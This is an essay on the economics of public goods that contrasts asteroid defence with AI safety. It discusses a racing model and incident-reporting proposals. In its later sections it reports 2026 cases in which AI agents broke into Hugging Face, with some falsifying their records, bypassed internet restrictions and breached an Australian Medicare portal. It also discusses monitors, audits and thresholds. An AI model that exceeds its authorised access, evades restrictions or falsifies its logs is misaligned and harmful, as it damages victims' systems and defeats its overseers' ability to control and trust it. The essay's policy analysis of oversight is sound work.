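A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, such as clean air. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other cases:

$$X_{\text{weakest link}} = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n) \qquad X_{\text{best shot}} = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

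where $x_i$ is the effort of contributor $i$ and $X$ is the amount everyone gets. A sea wall that several villages build in sections is a weakest-link good, because the water comes in at the lowest section. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good. The Richmond Fed uses it as an example, since one successful interception protects everyone.

In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett uses asteroid defence as an example of what he calls a "single best effort" good. A Japan Times article (2007) gives a version of the book's opening scene, in which scientists announce a 10% chance of a catastrophic collision in ten years and governments spend whatever it takes to prevent it. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's classification. On this view, some country will probably protect the planet without anyone having to enforce an agreement,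 because at least one has both the means and enough to gain.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall further short of the ideal for best-shot goods than for ordinary public goods, and come closer to it for weakest-link goods. Experiments with volunteers in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported this.

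Barrett and Hirshleifer can both be right. Suppose a defence system costs $10 billion and is worth $12 billion to one country and $8 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion to four others. The first country builds it, and the others pay nothing because a second system would add nothing. If the cost rises to $15 billion, no country builds it, although it is worth $30 billion to the five together. Barrett's optimism applies when an asteroid is already on its way and the gain to a threatened country would exceed almost any cost, while Hirshleifer's pessimism applies in the years beforehand, when governments decide how much to spend on a danger that may never appear.

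### Where one country's effort is not enough

Asteroid searches do not fit the best-shot pattern, because a telescope sees only part of the sky. From Arizona, at 32 degrees north, about a quarter of the sky never rises more than 30 degrees above the horizon, and the air dims and blurs faint objects that low. Surveys in Arizona and Hawaii could therefore miss an asteroid approaching from the far south. The ATLAS telescopes in Chile and South Africa have narrowed this gap, and the Rubin Observatory should narrow it further. But American institutions run these surveys too, so the wider coverage has done little to spread the cost.

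The theory also assumes that a deflection is equally good for everyone. A country that pays for a mission by itself can choose which way to push the asteroid, and a push that fails halfway may move the impact point to a country that had no say. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, a small group of nations has the expertise and resources to protect the planet. Those nations would make decisions about everyone else's risk.

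A best-shot good is also only as reliable as whoever supplies it. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) quoted a National Academy of Sciences report that only the United States had an active government-sponsored programme to find and track dangerous asteroids. Other countries do more now, but the effort still depends heavily on American politics. In mid-November 2026 NASA was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. Casey Dreier, in The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), thought it very likely that the final budget would have to wait for the new Congress in January.

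So far Congress has protected NEO Surveyor. It gave the telescope $300 million for fiscal 2026, more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Congress could keep funding the telescope generously for years, but nobody else has promised to take over if it stops.

### Who pays now

Chevalier (2025), an economist studying what governments spend on remote catastrophes, estimates in *Existential AI risk* that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024.

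| Payer | Contribution | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | about $300 million in 2025 | NASA's planetary defence, mostly NEO Surveyor |
| Europe | about €318 million a year for three years | ESA's whole Space Safety programme, of which asteroids are one part |
| Japan | mainly equipment | Solar arrays and an infrared camera for the Ramses mission to Apophis, and possibly a shared launch |
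| China | no comparable public figure | A planned asteroid impact test of its own |

ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (2025) announced €955 million for the programme over three years, an increase of 30%. Three missions take most of the money, and only one of them, Ramses, concerns asteroids. Its main contracts come to about €150 million (ESA, 2026), and ESA has to launch it by spring 2028 to reach Apophis in time.

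Chevalier uses a "generous" estimate of $193 million a year for Europe's spending on asteroid defence and concludes that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States. The gap is probably wider, because that estimate is roughly two-thirds of ESA's whole Space Safety budget before the increase. Chevalier also writes that other countries are not spending meaningfully at all, which is somewhat unfair to Japan.

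Apart from NEO Surveyor, NASA planned to spend only about $40 million a year on planetary defence. If other countries paid for surveys and follow-up on a similar scale, the network would depend much less on the United States.

### What spending would be justified

In 2010 a committee of American scientists declined to name an ideal budget because, as they wrote in the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), there was no universally acceptable way to define one. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on the search. The committee described what three larger budgets would buy:

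- $10 million a year would keep the existing surveys and radar going, but they would never find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres.
- $50 million would probably complete that search by 2030, using a new telescope on the ground.
- $250 million for somewhat under a decade would pay for overlapping surveys and a test of deflection in space.

The committee's highest budget would be around $370 million at today's prices, and American spending is about a fifth below that. The committee warned that its cost estimates were crude, and the search is going more slowly than it hoped, but the United States has carried out the deflection test.

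Other estimates are much higher. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes a 2007 analysis by the economist Jason Matheny, who thought $16 billion to $32 billion a year would be warranted, 50 to 100 times what the United States spends now. He multiplied the lives at risk by the value governments usually put on saving a life. Surveys have since found most of the large asteroids that made up the risk, so his figure is out of date.

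Chevalier used the same idea in reverse, to work out how highly the United States must value a life if its spending makes sense. She assumed a yearly chance of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would destroy the country or a large part of it, and guessed that $3 billion of spending had halved this. Over ten years, for 340 million people, that gives

$$\frac{\$3\ \text{billion}}{1.2 \times 10^{-5} \times 340\ \text{million}} \approx \$0.74\ \text{million per life}$$

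which is a tenth of the $7.5 million she uses as a benchmark. She concludes that the country spends too little, even though a 2023 survey found that only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not do this work.

Her conclusion is doubtful because she starts from the risk as it was before anyone searched the sky. The surveys had found most of the largest asteroids by 2009, before the spending she counts. Boslough estimates the remaining risk at about 100 deaths a year worldwide, of which the American share would be about four. At $14.2 million a life, the value that a US road safety agency uses, removing the whole risk would be worth $60 million a year to Americans and $1.4 billion to the world. On these figures, the United States spends about five times what its own citizens' safety would justify, while the world as a whole spends too little. This calculation is rough because it relies on a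 single estimate of deaths and gives no extra weight to losing a whole city at once.

The most detailed study, by Asa Palley and four colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Their decision tree, described by the Darden School of Business, had more than 200 branches. They found that the Rubin telescope was worth its cost if a life is worth more than $1.18 million, and that adding NEO Surveyor was worthwhile above $3 million. If they counted lives everywhere, as their examples suggest, a government that cared only about Americans would need to value each life at about $70 million to justify NEO Surveyor. They also assumed that the spacecraft would cost $800 million. Its 2026 and planned 2027 budgets alone total three-quarters of that, but it would be worthwhile for the world even at double the assumed cost.

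The pure theory of self-interest therefore does not explain why the United States pays so much. Prestige, science and jobs probably explain part of it, but none of them gives other governments a reason to share the cost.

### Why AI safety is closer to a weakest-link good

Suppose that five AI developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

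$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

If five AI developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%. Making one developer perfectly safe lowers this only to $1 - 0.98^4$, or 7.8%. By contrast, if five space agencies each launch an independent mission with an 80% chance of deflecting an asteroid, all five will fail only about three times in 10,000. If one agency had a perfect method, the asteroid would be deflected even if the other four missions failed.

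The 2% figure is invented, and the developers' risks are probably not independent. If all five used the same flawed method and it failed for all of them or for none, the total risk would stay at 2%. The example also differs from Hirshleifer's strict definition, because each developer's improvement still helps a little. When the risks are small and equal, they roughly add up, as in an ordinary public good.

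When one developer is much less careful than the others, it accounts for most of the total risk. If four developers each carry a 0.1% risk and the fifth carries 10%, the total is 10.4%. Eliminating one careful developer's risk lowers the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, while halving the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 5.4%. The careful developers cannot offset the fifth one's risk by spending more on their own safety.

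Hirshleifer expected people to contribute well to weakest-link goods, because anyone who shirks reduces their own benefit. He thought this explained why people are often unselfish in disasters. But his reasoning assumes that shirking brings no other reward, and an AI developer that skimps on safety may reach the market sooner. AI Impacts therefore puts avoiding a race in another of Barrett's categories, "mutual restraint", alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons. These goods depend on countries not doing something that would benefit them individually. Chevalier expects the same problem between governments. If the United States slowed its own developers, countries that badly wanted the economic benefits might deliberately take more risk.

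### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this temptation mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model rests on a few assumptions:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters.
- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution costs speed.
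- The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$. The number $e$ is called enmity. At $e = 1$, a team dislikes losing the race as much as it dislikes a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below $s - \Delta$, and its expected value is then at most $s - \Delta$. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The second team gives up when

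$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or full safety if that is more than 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The leader reduces safety because the second team might act recklessly, even if it never does.

When the maximum capability is 1, the equations give these chances of disaster.

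| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and more enmity between them, but less dangerous when skill counts for more. With a maximum capability of 4, the risk for two bitter rivals who know each other's strength falls from 67% to 23%, because the leader is usually too far ahead to catch.

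In every row of the table, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, although people usually assume that openness helps. A team that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so the cut is less tempting. But once teams know their own capability, as real developers mostly do, publishing every team's capability either makes the race safer or makes no difference.

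The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. It also assumes that safety always slows a developer down, although customers sometimes prefer the safer product. The model's more useful result is that a developer's caution depends on how far ahead it is and how much it minds losing.

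### Whether one developer could supply safety for everyone

One objection to the weakest-link view is that safety methods are knowledge, so a single developer could discover them and share them with the rest. AI Impacts accepts this for the technical problems of making an AI's goals match people's and keeping it under control, and puts these problems in the same category as asteroid defence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how governments could develop and share such methods through a joint research project on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The project would have its own computing power and get access to models through agreements with the leading developers.

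The five-developer example gives the objection considerable support. Suppose one developer finds a method that cuts any user's annual risk from 2% to 0.2%. If all five adopt it, the total annual risk falls from 9.6% to 1.0%. If one refuses, the total is only 2.8%, so most of the benefit is kept. But the hold-out then accounts for more than two-thirds of the remaining risk, and the other four cannot reduce that share through better research.

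Whether developers would adopt the method depends mainly on how much it slows them down. In the racing model, a method that halved the loss of speed for a given level of safety would double the safety that a narrow leader chooses, from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example above. A method that caused no loss of speed would end the race to cut corners. A rival that copies the method without paying for the research makes everyone safer, so free-riding is not a problem here. The danger is that rivals will ignore the method. A shared research project is therefore worth having, particularly if it looks for methods that barely slow developers down, but someone would still have to get the last developer to use them.

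A developer with a safe and far more capable system might instead protect everyone from other developers' mistakes, much as one country could deflect an asteroid. AI safety would then be fully a best-shot good. This protection would also require one developer or government to gain enormous power over the rest, and AI Impacts expects the fear of that to set off a race.

### Restraint and its limits in 2026

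A paper summarised in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) reviews three kinds of solution to problems like this: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation. The events of 2026 mostly tested self-organisation, and the test began badly.

The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the leader's rule in the racing model. The change is good evidence that a company finds it hard to keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage and binds nobody else.

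OpenAI's pauses are evidence on the other side. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A week later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

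These decisions probably cost OpenAI money, so a developer can stop by itself, even in a race. But each followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, which the company had reason to fix even if it cared only about itself. Its rivals carried on, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the five-developer example, a two-week pause by one developer lowers the year's 9.6% risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, unless that developer uses the time to make its later work safer.

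Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, according to ANI's report on the reactions, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei.

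The step that companies took alone was the easiest one, because evaluators slow a developer down only a little. A company that slows down needs the others to do the same, and within days one held out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

Some developers have asked the government to impose rules on all of them, including OpenAI, which called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Such a request makes sense for a company that would accept limits only if its competitors faced them too, though rules can also help a large company by burdening smaller ones. Donald Trump refused, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported.

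On the same day, he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord includes most of the leading American developers, and a weakest-link good needs broad participation. But it is voluntary and has no legal force, so any company can leave. Even binding rules may not last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 presidential order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. That requirement ended when the administration changed.

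## Which parts of the asteroid arrangement could serve for AI

Like the White House accord, IAWN and SMPAG depend on voluntary participation. They still got a warning to every UN member state within three days of 2024 YR4 passing the agreed threshold. Governments that cannot agree on binding rules for AI might therefore be able to copy parts of the asteroid arrangement.

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed using the asteroid arrangement as a model for AI. Writers on AI coordination usually borrow from fields where the danger comes from institutions that may prefer to keep quiet about it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws on three models. In the United States, a lead agency for each critical industry runs standing channels for sharing information with its companies. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to report outbreaks. The International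 Atomic Energy Agency has a standard way to classify incidents, so countries can understand each other's reports without first agreeing on terms. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that companies report dangerous AI capabilities to government agencies, much as security researchers report software flaws.

These are sensible choices, since an asteroid has no owner who might hide it. But planetary defence offers what they mostly lack, an example of governments preparing before a disaster. *The coordination gap* points out that AI governance has to build its capacity before the kind of disaster that usually prompts governments to act. The UN's asteroid team settled on its main proposals before the Chelyabinsk explosion, but that took more than a decade, and governments may not have that long with AI.

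### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows how slowly a warning can travel when nobody has agreed on a procedure. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, carry out instructions without a password. The agent read program files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

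OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the public address for reporting security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

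| | Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From knowing to giving notice | 2 days after the chance of impact passed 1% | at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach |
| From notice to the top of government | 1 day, to the delegations of all 193 UN members | 9 days, to one Prime Minister's office |
| Time left when the notice went out | almost 8 years | none, since the breach was 83 days old |

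The comparison favours the asteroid network because it had watched the odds rise for a month before it had to act. Still, the 83 days consist of two delays that need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and better monitoring could have shortened that time. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone, a delay that a rule could have prevented.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A parliamentary committee on AI questioned the company in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology.

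Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical people. He said the company now thought it better to give notice at once, even with partial information. The asteroid centres had also held back their results in January 2025 while they compared calculations, but they had a threshold for when to stop waiting.

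The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports a less dramatic exchange that was probably the most important. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without an email from OpenAI, which was both the company responsible and the government's only source of warning.

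Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. This let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours the week before the hearing, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, reported by the company while it was under national scrutiny. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

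### Open data

Asteroid data can be public because astronomers around the world can observe the same object and nobody loses by publishing its position. The evidence about an AI agent, however, is mainly logs on its developer's computers.

At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case like OpenAI's. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search. Repeating it would also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. At that rate, eleven weeks of review would cost about as much as the $37.9 million NASA planned to spend in a year on all its planetary defence work apart from NEO Surveyor.

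Full openness would be unwise even if the developers agreed to it. Logs can contain customers' private information, and other attackers could use a detailed account of a break-in to repeat it. Victims may also want to keep an incident quiet. The security chief at Services Australia, Garrett McDonald, told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. It was reasonable to stay silent for a few days while staff repaired the portal, but the minister's office was also worried about being asked when it had told the AI Safety Institute.

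AI's nearest equivalent to a shared public record is the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments. It gives governments a common account of published research, but it does not collect incident logs or cover recent events inside companies. A closer copy of the Minor Planet Center would be a protected archive where developers deposited logs of serious incidents, with a public summary released once the victims had fixed their systems. Governments would have to make the deposits mandatory, because developers with embarrassing incidents would have the most reason not to take part.

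### Independent calculation

Agreement between the three asteroid centres is reassuring because they could have reached different results from the same observations. For AI, the equivalents are independent evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities.

These groups can check one another's work when a model is public. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The most capable American models are closed, so outsiders need the developer's permission to examine them, as METR did when it studied the Hugging Face attack.

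According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies in the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from entering systems they have no reason to enter, which was the fault in Australia. But each company will hire its own auditor, so no model has to be examined by more than one.

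Having several auditors would help, but only as far as the logs allow. Suppose an auditor overlooks a serious fault 30% of the time, and in 10% of cases the logs do not show the fault at all. One auditor then misses

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 37\%$$

of serious faults. Two auditors working separately would miss 18%, and three would miss 12%. No number of auditors could get below 10%. The figures are invented, but the false records in the Hugging Face transcripts show that faulty logs are a real problem. The asteroid centres have the same weakness when an observation is wrong, but they can ask another telescope to look again.

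Independent evaluation could work for AI if governments guaranteed access to the models and logs, and if the company being evaluated did not choose all the evaluators. Some evaluators would also need to run the model themselves, which is the closest equivalent to checking an asteroid observation with a second telescope.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

The large developers already have thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describe capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, that should lead the company to add safeguards. Like IAWN, each company decides what it will do before it has a worrying result. But the company also runs the tests, judges the result and can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February. Crossing a company's threshold mainly starts work inside the company, whereas crossing IAWN's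 sends a notice to governments.

A 1% threshold would be useless for loss of control because nobody can calculate the probability, so the trigger would have to be something that has already happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests it could be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in another country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

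The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, since Services Australia rated its impact as low. Triolo's threshold might produce too many notices. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, while an asteroid like 2024 YR4 reaches IAWN's threshold about once in 50 years. Officials who received 100 notices in a few months would probably stop reading them. Chan's threshold would produce few notices, but they would arrive after the damage.

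A two-level rule would probably work better. Developers would report every unauthorised entry to their own government and to the victim, and governments would notify one another only about the more worrying ones. These could be entries in which agents worked together without permission, hid what they did or kept their access after someone tried to remove it. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, because hundreds of agents took part and some falsified their records, but on the published evidence the Medicare breach would not.

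According to *The coordination gap*, AI's many uses blur the boundaries between kinds of incident and make thresholds arbitrary. This is a difficulty, but IAWN's 1% threshold is also a compromise. A somewhat arbitrary threshold can work if everyone accepts it beforehand and outsiders can check whether an event has crossed it. They can't check this for an AI developer's threshold as long as only the developer can see the evidence.

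### One route for notices

One UN office sends every government the same asteroid notice. No UN office seems to do this for AI, and in Australia news of the breach did not spread easily even within one government. Services Australia treated the breach as an ordinary security flaw, and had not contacted the AI Safety Institute when a member of the minister's staff asked about it on the ninth day. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned in 2024, writing about US agencies, that autonomy and deception in AI models fall less clearly within any existing agency's responsibilities than cyber or biological risks do.

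An office that is always open would be among the easiest parts of the asteroid arrangement to copy. Each government would need to name one, and developers would need to know how to reach it. Companies could use it without sharing their logs, though somebody would have to make sure they used it.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring notices. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under that limit, OpenAI's notice to Australia would have been due by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it came. But a low-impact breach might not count as serious, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses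 only for research or development before release. The model that broke into the portal was internal. The EU's rules also give countries outside the bloc no right to a warning.

### The channel between the United States and China

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that on 25 September, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Chinese foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

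EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that none of the written statements included that promise. In early December the channel had been announced but still had no published procedure, and the two leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

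The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that agents found in its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A notice that arrived before the victim had detected anything would be much more convincing than an explanation afterwards. A notice that took 83 days, as in Australia, would probably come too late to help.

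Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the American end of the channel could pass on only what a company chose to tell it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and find technical staff to run the channel.

Unlike an asteroid warning, a report of an AI incident may reveal what a country's companies' models can do and how poorly the companies control them. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how both sides protect sensitive information. Notices could give the time, the systems affected and a statement that the intrusion was unintended, but leave out how the model got in. That would protect the secrets and still calm the other side, although a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same notice.

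### A separate planning group

Because IAWN is separate from SMPAG, the planning group, the people who calculate the odds of an asteroid impact have no mission of their own to promote. An AI developer may be the party that caused an incident, the only one that saw it and the one that can shut the system down. A separate planning group would therefore be more valuable for AI than for asteroids, and harder to set up.

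Australia set up a taskforce only after the breach. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends preparing earlier. A lead agency for each kind of risk would convene a working group, and companies would write response plans. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as an open question how countries' cyber and defence institutions could work together in an AI emergency, so a SMPAG for AI would have to start almost from nothing.

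Such a group could do much of its work without company data. It could find out who has the legal power to disconnect a data centre, which hospitals and power companies could keep running if a cloud provider shut down, and whom to call at night. Planetary defence gives a good reason to do this early. According to the Outer Space Institute, decisions made before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid often determine which choices remain afterwards. Similarly, an AI developer that has not kept its logs or cannot quickly cancel its agents' passwords would have fewer choices in an emergency.

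An AI counterpart to SMPAG would have to ask developers whether its plans would work. SMPAG can calculate how far a push will move an asteroid, but only people who know a model and the computers it runs on can say whether a shutdown order would reach every copy.

### Regular exercises

Exercises would transfer best to AI, because an invented incident belongs to no company and involves no trade secrets. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that governments simulate a high-risk scenario every few months to check that they can halt AI training runs and withdraw released systems. This goes further than SMPAG's exercises, which are done only on paper. A government and a developer could start by stopping a small training run, which would cost little and show whether the order reached the right people.

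A simpler exercise would have helped Australia. If OpenAI had sent a mock notice in the spring, both sides would probably have learned that staff checked the inbox once a day and that nobody had planned to tell the AI Safety Institute. People who have practised together also know whom to call. SMPAG considers standing relationships critical to a cohesive team when a real threat appears, and exercises are one of the few ways to build them between emergencies.

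The exercises would need to include AI developers, preferably Chinese ones too. They should also cover a decision that SMPAG's last exercise skipped, in which a government must choose whether to act on advice that is expensive to follow. For AI, that would mean deciding whether to order a company to withdraw a product that millions of people use, on evidence that the company disputes.

### Warning without the power to stop anyone

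The main objection to copying any of this is that IAWN and SMPAG never had to restrain anybody, so they need no inspectors and no power to shut down a company. Both *Taking control* and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore combine early warning with the power to halt AI development. *Taking control* proposes an international body to enforce a limit on the computing power used to train any model. It argues that governments could check compliance because the most advanced training requires huge amounts of specialised hardware, which only a few data centres have.

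The objection is right about the worst cases, since a notice would not restore control of a system that its developer had already lost control of. But the proposal depends on the major AI powers recognising the danger and agreeing not to race, which they had not done by late 2026. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A warning system that needs no such agreement is at least possible now.

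Warnings would be useful too. Services Australia had no power over OpenAI, but it took its portal offline five days after OpenAI's email and then repaired the code. The other organisations that OpenAI notified had the same opportunity. In most of the known incidents of 2026, the victim could fix the vulnerability once somebody had pointed it out. Warnings would also give governments a record of how often agents escape their limits, which they would need before deciding on stronger measures.

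But warnings from a careful developer do not cover a careless one, and a company can ignore even a legal duty to report if nobody is likely to find out. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. If a hidden breach has a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is only $30 million, and the bad publicity from reporting might cost more. If inspections raised that chance to 50%, the expected fine would be $300 million. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach without being forced to, so companies do not decide on fines alone. Still, a reporting duty needs some inspection to work on the companies least inclined to report, and inspections could begin without any power to stop a training run.
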